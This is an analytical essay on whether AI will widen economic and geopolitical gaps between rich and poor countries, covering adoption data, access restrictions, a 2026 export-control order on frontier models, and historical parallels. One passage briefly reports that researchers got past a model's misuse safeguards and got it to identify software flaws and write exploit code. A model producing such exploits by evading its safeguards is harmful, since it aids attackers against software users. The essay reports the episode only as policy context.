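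The World Bank is nonetheless optimistic overall, because most people in poor countries do work that generative AI can't yet do. According to the World Bank's announcement of the report, *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. It could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies and 18.7 percent in high-income ones. The report's foreword gives higher figures for automation, at less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and more than a third in rich ones, but the ratio is similar. The report concludes that developing economies have more to gain from AI and less to fear.

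These figures are good news for people who already have jobs, but they don't contradict the IMF model. In the model, rich countries gain more because they have more expensive labour to replace. A country where AI can do few of the jobs avoids layoffs but also misses the savings. The figures also count only existing jobs, so they leave out the factory jobs a country was hoping to attract.

### What poorer countries lack

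UNDP puts more weight on practical obstacles than on wages. In December 2025, its chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Philip Schellekens, described two gaps between rich and poor countries. The capability gap is the difference in how well countries can use AI. Rich countries can quickly apply it to health care, education and industry, while poorer ones have patchy systems that many people can't reach. The vulnerability gap is the difference in how well countries can cope with the harm AI causes. Poor countries often can't afford to retrain workers who lose their jobs, as rich ones can. A government that lacks reliable records may leave its neediest citizens out of an automated welfare system, and one without technical staff may come to depend on foreign software it can't check.

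UNDP's evidence comes mainly from Asia and the Pacific, where income per person in the richest country is about 200 times that in the poorest, the widest range of any region. Internet access there has grown rapidly, but skills lag. Only one in four people in the region's cities can use basic spreadsheet functions, and fewer than one in five can in the countryside. Women are more exposed than men because they hold more of the clerical jobs that AI can automate, and in several countries they are also much less likely to own a phone. UNDP expects AI to raise productivity by 3 to 5 percent in finance but by less than 1 percent in agriculture. An economy made up largely of small farms would therefore gain less than a financial centre, even if both had equally good access to AI.

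Elsewhere the obstacles are more basic. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack a dependable internet connection, according to the World Bank. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that about 900 million people in the region are offline. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the electricity, connection or device needed to use AI. It also finds that AI use drops sharply in countries with a GDP below $20,000 per person.

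In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) use another IMF model to simulate a world economy in which countries differ in how much of their industry AI can affect, how prepared they are to adopt it, and how easily they can get the data and technology. They estimate that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference, but they expect much of it to remain, presumably because a country can't quickly change what its people do for a living.

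UNDP cites research by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri that separates how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people use it once it arrives. Over two centuries, the delays have become shorter, but the gap in intensity of use between rich and poor countries has grown. If AI follows this pattern, chatbots could be available in every country within a few years and the income gap could still widen.

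### Who uses AI, and for what

Microsoft publishes the most regular estimates of AI use by country. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period and compares the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the Global South. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Those for the latest quarter come from a Chinese news report on Microsoft's release, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

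| Share of people aged 15 to 64 using generative AI (percent) | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Gap in percentage points | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North's share divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft reports, but the ratio has barely changed, because use has grown by about 17 percent in the North and 15 percent in the South since late 2025. With most technologies, the gap in points widens while the leaders are still gaining users quickly and narrows once they have few left to gain. The figures so far don't show whether the South is only a few years behind or will stay behind.

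Income explains only part of the pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, 64 percent of working-age people in Singapore and more than 70 percent in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI. The United States, which leads the world in developing AI, ranked 21st with 33 percent, and Japan was at 25 percent.

Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population, according to the Korean outlet Digital Today. The adjustments matter most where few people use Microsoft software, so the estimates are probably least reliable for countries where people go online mainly by phone. Microsoft also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who uses one all day.

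In surveys, about 23 percent of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States, and the World Bank finds a wider gap in advanced uses. The gap is narrower among small firms. One in five of those surveyed across six developing economies used chatbots, modestly below the American share. Most adopters used AI to look things up, write and translate, and few had changed how they operated.

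People in poorer countries also use AI for different purposes. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) examined about 687,000 conversations that some 55,000 people in 227 countries and territories had with Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The study sampled up to 250 people per country, all of whom had used the chatbot at least five times, and used an AI model to sort each conversation by purpose. The model's labels matched a human reviewer's 74 percent of the time, slightly more often than two human reviewers' labels matched each other.

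People in poorer countries tended to use the chatbot more for schoolwork, with a correlation of −0.64 between schoolwork use and income per person (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Use for paid work and job hunting was also more common in poorer countries, with a weaker correlation of −0.38, while leisure use was more common in richer ones, at +0.69. This reverses what researchers found in the early years of the internet, when better-off people used it more for productive purposes and poorer people used it more for entertainment.

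If students in poor countries are learning more, the effect on income could be large but would take years to appear. Daepp and Slaughter offer two less hopeful explanations. Students may be the first to try AI in any country, and poorer countries may have been at an earlier stage of adoption. Or professionals in rich countries may have been paying for better chatbots, leaving the free one to people with time to spare. The data also don't show whether students learned something or had the chatbot do their homework.

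Language limits who can benefit. The researchers compared use of the chatbot in different languages with models' scores on a multilingual test of knowledge and reasoning. Across 15 models, the average score was 65 percent in European languages, 58 percent in those of Asia and Oceania, and 41 percent in African ones. People seldom used languages in which models scored below about 65 percent, and hardly anyone used an African language. In much of Africa and Asia, people wrote to the chatbot in English more often than the number of English speakers would suggest, so the early users probably came from an educated minority. Models have improved since 2024, and Microsoft credits better performance in Asian languages for part of the rapid growth in AI use in Japan, South Korea and Thailand in early 2026.

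### How much wider the gap could become

The Council of Economic Advisers' paper is mostly about which country is ahead in AI. The Council wants to extend the American lead, whereas UNDP wants to prevent a wider gap between rich and poor countries. The paper ranks countries by AI investment, model performance and AI use, and puts the United States first on most measures, China second and the European Union third. American companies attracted 109 billion dollars of private AI investment in 2024, compared with 9 billion in China.

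The Council's estimates range from about 1 to 45 percent of GDP and come from studies that have little in common. At the low end, Acemoglu expects AI to raise American GDP by 0.9 to 1.6 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects 7 percent worldwide. A paper from the Bank for International Settlements gives 20 to 45 percent for the United States, assuming that AI affects every part of the economy at least somewhat. For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that earlier information technology raised American GDP by about 14 percent. It also argues that AI investment was already adding to GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in early 2025, which seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This argument is weak because building data centres adds to GDP during construction, whereas the forecasts are about lasting gains from using AI.

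All these estimates are for the United States or the world as a whole, so they don't show how the gains would be divided among countries. They can still give a rough upper limit on how much the gap would widen. Suppose rich countries received the whole gain and the poorest countries none. Average incomes in rich countries are now a little over fifty times those in the poorest. A gain at the top of Alonso and colleagues' range would raise that to about sixty times, and a 45 percent gain would raise it to a little over seventy. The ratio of British to Indian incomes doubled between 1820 and 1900, so even the highest estimate would fall short of the nineteenth-century change unless incomes in the poorest countries also fell.

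The comparison changes if AI keeps raising the rate of growth. UNDP suggests that AI could add 2 percentage points or more to annual growth. If only rich countries received that boost, the ratio would double in about 35 years. The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis and so considers only one-time gains that countries collect over a decade or so. This omission matters because a much larger divergence would come mostly from growth that continues or speeds up.

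A wider income gap would also change the balance of power less than one might expect. A country with a fiftieth of American income per person already has few ways to resist American pressure, and falling to a sixtieth would make little difference. Countries such as India, Indonesia and Viet Nam would lose more, because they have been gaining international influence through fast growth and would lose it if the growth stopped.

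### Evidence that poorer countries could keep up

Many developing countries were catching up with rich ones before generative AI arrived. The Council describes the past 25 years as a great convergence, in which many poorer nations grew faster than the richest. UNDP agrees, but adds that it was "only great for some". Computers, mobile phones and the internet all spread during those years, so new technology doesn't automatically widen the gap. But much of the catching up happened in China and its neighbours, which relied on exporting manufactured goods, a route that automation may now close. The convergence had also weakened by the time AI spread. The World Bank reports that developing economies are in their weakest period of growth in three decades.

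Even in the World Bank's worst-case estimates, AI would raise the growth that developing economies can sustain above the average of the early 2020s. This would improve people's lives, but the gap could still widen, since growth in rich countries might speed up by more. The World Bank warns that without deliberate action, AI could widen the differences between countries.

Middle-income countries accounted for half of global AI use in 2024, according to a World Bank study that the Council cites. That is another reason for hope, because it is a large share for the size of their economies, but it is less than their share of the world's population, which is about three-quarters. India, Brazil and Indonesia are already adopting the technology. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people and accounted for nearly all the remaining use, roughly four times as much per person as middle-income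 countries. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent. The study measured visits to AI websites, so it reflects how often people use AI as well as how many do. That may be why it shows a larger gap than Microsoft's count of users, although it is also two years older.

Research on individual workers offers the most direct challenge to the pessimistic view. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as a software company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved most, while the best became only slightly faster and their work got slightly worse. The assistant had been trained on successful conversations, so in effect it passed on the best agents'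 methods to the newest. AI might similarly pass on expertise in countries that are short of doctors, teachers and engineers.

The World Bank describes AI tools that supply scarce skills at a price poor countries can afford. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones gave pupils nearly an extra year of learning for as little as 5 dollars each. In Bangladesh, AI that reads medical images let clinics screen 40 percent more patients a day for diabetic eye damage. But a tool that suits one country doesn't always suit another. In Nigeria, a medical AI trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions justified.

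These results are limited evidence about national income. The Philippine agents already had computers, good connections, fluent English and an employer that set up the software for them, and the study did not include people without these things. The extra output also may not benefit the Philippines. If agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, the client needs about 13 percent fewer hours of work. The country gains only if the lower cost attracts enough new business to make up for the lost hours, or if the agents move to better-paid work. A later version of the assistant may also answer customers without an agent.

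In the IMF paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) pay particular attention to countries below a threshold of human capital, meaning the education and skills that let people learn and adapt a technology. They suggest that if AI mainly makes skilled workers and capable firms more productive, countries above the threshold will pull further ahead. If it makes other technologies cheaper and easier to adopt, a country could make progress with fewer trained people than South Korea or China needed. The studies of workers and the World Bank's examples support the second possibility, while the surveys of firms, which show the widest gaps in advanced uses, support the first.

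## The view that countries without frontier AI will depend on access others can withdraw

A country that adopts AI quickly and uses it well could still be vulnerable, because a foreign company owns the models and a foreign government can tell that company whom to serve. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026), the policy writer Anton Leicht raises this concern about the 193 countries without a frontier AI developer. He assumes that AI will keep improving, that American developers will collect most of the profits, and that power will go to whoever uses the best AI. Economists who expect AI to add only a few percent to output would dispute these assumptions.

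### Growing richer while losing influence

Many people in the San Francisco AI industry fear that automation will leave most workers in a "permanent underclass". Leicht thinks Americans have better protection against this than foreigners do. If AI made its developers enormously rich and put millions out of work, American voters could press their government to tax the developers to support the unemployed, or to restrict automation. A clerk in Lisbon who lost her job to the same AI could vote only in Portugal, whose government would have no developer to tax and little influence over one in California.

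Portugal couldn't avoid the disruption by staying out of AI. Foreign firms using AI could still undercut Portuguese exporters, and criminals could use it against Portuguese banks. Portugal would be less certain to get the benefits, since companies would design new products mainly for customers in countries with full access to the best models.

Such countries could still grow, which is why Leicht writes of a periphery rather than an underclass. He reports that American insiders talk as if 5 percent annual growth were the minimum. Suppose the US grew at that rate for thirty years while a country with a fifth of its output grew at 2 percent. The smaller economy would expand by 81 percent but fall from a fifth of American output to about a twelfth. Leicht expects such a country's exports to buy a shrinking share of what the world produces, and its army and industry to be weak compared with the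 leaders'. The country would lose power as well as relative income, so Leicht's periphery is closer to a lasting divergence than the gap that uneven adoption alone would produce.

Leicht may underrate the influence of large markets. The EU's AI Act gives officials the power to demand information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them, as the British defence institute RUSI explains in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But that power works only on developers who want European customers, and the US government might forbid those developers to serve Europe. Leicht fears that middle powers will react to this weakness by shutting out American AI in favour of inferior domestic models, and would prefer that they bargain for access.

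### Why being a few months behind could matter

American restrictions would do little harm if other countries could always get nearly equal AI from someone else. So far they often have, because companies called fast followers have reproduced the leaders' methods within months. Leicht doubts this can continue, because training and running advanced models costs more and more, and the followers are falling further behind the American leaders in the money they can raise for compute. He also sees Chinese companies beginning to keep their models closed, which would deprive other countries of open-weight models they could run themselves.

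Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that many other companies would have models in the same class as its most powerful one within six to twelve months.

Even a short lag could be harmful where AI systems compete directly because, Leicht argues, no fixed level of ability is good enough in such contests. A trading firm loses money if a rival's AI spots the same opportunity first, and security software that would have protected a bank a year earlier can fail against the tools attackers use now. A hospital's translation software, by contrast, remains just as useful when a foreign hospital has something better.

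Leicht warns that a permanent two-month delay in access could quickly compound, but a delay doesn't compound by itself. A country that reaches every level of income two months after the leader is about half a percent poorer than the leader when growth is 3 percent a year, and about 4 percent poorer when growth is 30 percent. The loss becomes lasting only if early users take something that late users can't get back, such as patents, customers or stolen trade secrets. His case is therefore much stronger for finance, espionage and war than for most of the economy.

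### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 the American government and an American company both showed how access could depend on nationality. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, all American, that could use the model to repair their own systems, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations, unnamed in the announcement, also received access.

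Leicht writes that the initial list contained no firms or governments from outside the US. That is consistent with the named partners, but it overstates how closed the release was. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own tests of the model in April, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Leicht also calls the April model Mythos 5, the name of a later model.

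Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cited an anonymous official quoted by Bloomberg. But Anthropic told Axios that compute was "not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). If compute was the government's real concern, it was already thinking of AI as something to ration, with priority for American users.

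On 2 June the company extended the programme beyond its earlier plan, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, subject to security checks. By then the original partners had had exclusive access to the model for eight weeks, which matches Leicht's figure of a two-month head start. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to become the first EU body with access.

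President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI the same day. Leicht says the order gave the government exclusive access to new models for up to 30 days before release. But Chatham House points out in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that companies were only asked to submit their models, not required to.

### The export-control order of June 2026

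On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so that night it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government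 directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Its later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), found that even weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the results. If so, the order denied foreigners little of what the Amazon report had shown Fable 5 could do, because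 they could already use other models to do it.

The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Previous controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. Someone who uses a model over the internet never receives a copy of it, and for years the Commerce Department had told companies that remote use of software did not count as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that one of the rules in Lutnick's letter concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and that no one had previously used it to require licences for every foreigner in the world. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

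Close allies couldn't get the decision changed. Britain spent the following weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On 17 June, President Macron of France led talks at the G7 summit about giving "trusted partners" access, as Bloomberg reported in *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The summit produced no agreement on access.

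The government began to relent on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the order on both Anthropic models after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in exchange to find and fix security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Leicht cites the order as evidence of the danger but doesn't mention that the government lifted it.

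### How much power the cut-off revealed

The order shows that the power Leicht describes exists and that a US government can use it with very little preparation, since Lutnick needed only a letter. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce can impose the restrictions again. Michael Froman, president of the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control of frontier models in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* with China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. He says foreign users must now choose between models they could lose access to at any time and slightly less advanced alternatives, which are largely Chinese.

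But the US government didn't ask Britain, France or any other country for anything in return for access. Only an American company made concessions, and foreigners lost the models as a side effect of its dispute with the government. To produce a lasting divergence, a leading country would have to threaten a cut-off to win something, such as a trade concession or a military base, and the other country would have to give in.

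The episode is also a poor guide to how much such a threat would hurt. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when access ended, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. The European Commission still had a specialised OpenAI model for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That would not have helped in a wider dispute, because OpenAI is subject to the same American laws. A country that had run its hospitals, banks and tax offices on American models for ten years would suffer far more if it lost them all.

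Using the power also hurt the United States. Americans lost access to the models too, and Anthropic lost any sales they would have brought in. A cloud-computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of losing billions to a similar order, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, pointed out that the administration had given other countries a reason not to build on American AI while trying to persuade them to do so. By his count, 46 governments were already paying for some 135 projects to develop their own AI.

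Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led Europeans to look for alternatives to American technology. His comparison is less reassuring than it first appears. Foreign distrust lasted but did little to reduce dependence on American technology, and Chatham House notes that most countries still rely on some part of it.

The cost to Anthropic did not last either. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch kept its central estimate of Anthropic's value at around 1.1 trillion dollars and judged that most of the damage had disappeared once the order ended. Anthropic went public in November. A longer ban would have cost more, which is a reason to expect governments to keep such bans short. But part of the cost arose because Anthropic could not tell foreign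 users from American ones. By 26 June the government had a list of American organisations approved to use Mythos 5, and their foreign employees could use it too. With better identity checks, a future order could apply only to foreigners, and a government would then have less reason for restraint.

Access abroad also remained restricted after the order ended. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, about three months after Anthropic had offered it the technology, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Anthropic had released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have. The British institute that had tested the model in April did not receive the new version before its release, although comparable American bodies did, TNW reported, citing the *Financial Times*. No public order required Anthropic to exclude the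 institute, and the company has not explained why it did. The decision may have been an isolated one, since OpenAI let the same institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. In October, Anthropic invited security professionals to apply for access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Foreign governments therefore depend on the choices of individual companies as well as on Washington.

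### Britain's control of the telegraph cables

Britain held a comparable position in the late nineteenth century, when nearly all fast communication between continents went through submarine telegraph cables. British companies laid the first lasting cable across the Atlantic in 1866 and completed a submarine route to India in 1870. British interests owned about two-thirds of the world's cable length in 1892, according to the historian Daniel Headrick in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991). London had the investors, the cable factories and most of the specialised ships, and the empire supplied islands and ports where cables could come ashore. Other countries found it cheaper to pay for British service than to build their own cables.

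In peacetime the cable companies carried messages for anyone who paid, and Britain's leverage came mostly from information. In 1898, British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and the two countries came close to war. The British commander could report to London by telegraph, while the French government had to rely on British lines for news of its own officers. When the South African War began the next year, Britain censored telegrams to southern and eastern Africa and restricted the use of codes. The rules also covered messages that France and Germany sent to their own colonies in the region.

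Because of these experiences, rival governments paid for cables that made little commercial sense. Germany supported a domestic cable factory and opened a line to New York via the Azores in 1900. The United States had a cable across the Pacific by 1903, and France extended its network to West Africa. Even so, the British share of the world's cables was still about 56 percent in 1908, more than forty years after the Atlantic cable. Radio was another way to avoid British cables, and by 1914 a powerful German station near Berlin could reach Africa and the United States.

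Germany had its own telegraph cables, but they ran through waters that the British navy controlled. In the first hours of the First World War, a British ship cut them in the English Channel. Germany then had to rely on radio, which the British could intercept, and on the cables of neutral countries. A country that trains its own AI model but runs it on rented American servers would be similarly exposed.

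Britain used its control of telegraph cables sparingly while it wanted foreign customers, but fully in a war, when their business no longer mattered. The commercial losses that helped end the American order after 18 days might likewise matter little in a serious conflict. Open-weight models do give weaker countries one protection that they lacked with the telegraph, when Britain could cut a German cable at any time. No government can take back a model that someone abroad has already downloaded and can run on their own machines.

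## The view that AI spreads too fast for a lead to last

Models that anyone can download are also the best evidence for the most optimistic of the four views, that no country will stay ahead in AI long enough to dominate the others. On this view, rival developers can reproduce a new model within months, but companies, hospitals and ministries need years or decades to reorganise their work around a new technology. By the time a leading country could turn a better model into a much larger economy, its rivals would have an equally good model.

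Suppose a country takes ten years to adopt a certain kind of AI throughout its economy, adding a tenth of the economy each year. A rival gets an equally good model four months later and adopts it at the same pace. The rival will stay about 3 percentage points behind, which is too little for the leader to dictate terms. If one country adopted AI faster than the other, that difference would soon matter far more than the four months.

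### Ding's theory of how technology shifts power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the historical version of this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many scholars had argued that new powers rise by dominating leading sectors, the fastest-growing industries of their time, such as cotton textiles and later chemicals. The rising country invents first and collects most of the profits before others catch up. Ding thinks those profits are too narrow and too brief to lift a whole economy. He focuses instead on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. They raise a country's productivity only after many industries have adopted them, which takes decades, so the advantage goes to the country that spreads them most widely.

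Ding explains differences in adoption mainly by skills. A country needs many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, to adapt the technology to mines, breweries and shipyards. It also needs schools, professional societies and common standards to spread knowledge across industries.

In the late eighteenth century, France was at least Britain's equal in science, and Frenchmen invented chlorine bleaching and a machine for making paper in continuous rolls. But Britain had more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery, and they introduced it in one trade after another. A century later, Germany led the most scientific industry of the time, making most of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States, not Germany, replaced Britain as the most productive economy. American gunmakers had developed machine tools that cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable,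 and other American firms used such tools to make sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers while American science still lagged behind Germany's.

Ding's last case is Japan, which dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. Ding argues that it fell short because American companies used computers in more industries, helped by universities that had trained far more computer scientists than Japan's.

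Ding's theory is based on only three cases, all involving countries that were already rich or close to it. The theory also doesn't imply that leads are short. The United States passed Britain in productivity in the late nineteenth century and has stayed ahead since. Ding gives good reason to think a lead in invention will fade, but a lead in adoption can last more than a century, and one country could have both.

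It isn't clear which country is ahead in adopting AI. The United States ranked only 21st in Microsoft's count of generative AI users, but that count includes anyone who has tried a chatbot, whereas Ding is concerned with how thoroughly industries use a technology. He has argued elsewhere that China is much better at research than at spreading the results through its economy. If he is right, rankings of models and patents overstate China's prospects.

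### Why adoption may set the pace of AI's effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to AI and credit Ding as an influence. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity. They expect AI to change most work profoundly, but over decades, because its benefits and harms arise when people use it rather than when a laboratory develops it.

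Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, divides the process into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as code editors, which they have to make reliable enough to depend on. Individuals learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and customs adapt, which is often the slowest stage.

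His historical example is the electrification of factories. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they gained little. The large gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the factory around the flow of work. In the United States this took about forty years from the opening of the first power stations.

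Unlike electricity, a new AI ability can become available to hundreds of millions of customers overnight. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is deployment, not diffusion, which depends on people using the ability. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. These figures are old by AI standards, but they show that use can trail far behind access.

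Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up tasks that were not holding an organisation back. Earlier technology has already made office work faster, and the delays that remain are often due to regulation or a lack of coordination. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though failing to modernise it does obvious harm. In law and scientific research, competition can cancel the gain. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, neither is better off.

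The argument is less secure if AI can do the adapting. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself, but an AI system able to do the work of engineers and managers could help to reorganise a company. The country with the best AI would then adopt it fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on adoption come from laws and institutions that better AI can't change by itself. That answer is convincing for hospitals and airports, but less so for a new company or a government willing to suspend its own rules.

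They also argue that slow adoption holds back invention. Developers have already used most of what AI could learn from text on the internet, so further progress depends on real-world experience, as it did with self-driving cars, which took decades. If so, each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one, an implication described in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Theewssay also describes a counterargument, that an AI that is superhuman at programming might have developed general abilities that let it advance quickly in other fields without much feedback. How soon a leader could pull away depends partly on which view is right.

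### Britain's failed attempt to keep its machines at home

Industrial Britain is the best historical test of whether a leader can stop others from copying its technology. From 1719, Parliament made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad. An artisan who ignored an official warning to come home could lose his property in Britain and his rights as a subject. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery and many tools. Parliament did not let artisans leave freely until 1824, and it restricted the export of much machinery until 1843.

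The laws could not stop people from carrying knowledge in their heads. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789 without revealing his trade. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machinery in what is now Belgium by 1799, and his son John founded one of Europe's largest ironworks near Liège. Prussian officials obtained British machines and let local manufacturers study and copy them.

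By 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain. Germany had also overtaken Britain by 1913, when it had 14.8 percent of world manufacturing and Britain had 13.6 percent, according to Bairoch's estimates. Britain still manufactured more per person than Germany.

The bans failed, but more than a century passed between Slater's voyage and Germany overtaking Britain. Much of that delay had other causes, since Germany also had to build railways, train engineers and unite dozens of states. Meanwhile, Britain extended its rule across India and forced open China's ports. A lead that eventually disappears can still last long enough for the leader to use it. Anyone who expects copying to prevent an AI divergence has to show that rivals can copy the leader faster than the leader can exploit its advantage.

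Most of the world did not follow the United States and Germany, even after it could buy the machines legally. Indian investors opened cotton mills in Bombay from the 1850s, using machinery from Lancashire. In *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (1987), the economic historian Gregory Clark compared the world's cotton mills around 1910, when many used much the same equipment. He found that one worker in New England did as much work as 1.5 in Britain, 2.3 in Germany and nearly six in India, China or Japan.

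Cheap labour gave mill owners in Asia less reason to economise on workers, but Clark concluded that this could not explain most of the difference. Historians still dispute what does. A country could import the leading technology and still get far less out of it than others did. But low productivity in 1910 was not necessarily permanent, since Japan, which had reformed its government and schools, later caught up.

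### First arrival and intensity of use

Clark studied one industry, but Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found a similar pattern across many technologies over two centuries. Their research, which UNDP cites, showed that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner but that the gap in how intensively people use them has grown. The economists infer both the delay, or adoption lag, and the intensity of use from the curve of each technology's use over time in each country. A late arrival moves the whole curve to a later date, while less intensive use keeps it lower even after many years.

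Long lags in adopting technology account for a significant part of the divergence in incomes during the nineteenth century, and differences in how intensively countries used it account for the divergence during the twentieth. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Mestieri calculated that these changes in the spread of technology explain 80 percent of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. The calculation relies on a model that estimates income from technology use. It doesn't show why people in some countries use technology less, and low income is itself one likely reason.

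An example shows why shorter lags did not close the gap. If the best available technology improves by 2 percent a year, a country that gets everything a hundred years late has methods about a seventh as productive as the leader's. If the lag falls to ten years, the country is only 18 percent behind. But if it then uses each technology only a third as much as the leader does, it will remain far behind, and eliminating the remaining lag will hardly help.

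Those who expect AI to close gaps between countries and those who expect it to widen them are each right about one of these two measures. For AI, the adoption lag has nearly vanished. People in Lagos can use a model the day it is released in California, unless the developer or its government forbids it. But Microsoft's and the World Bank's figures show that intensity of use varies widely, and quick access hasn't removed such gaps in the past. AI might be an exception if it supplies the skills that people need to use it well.

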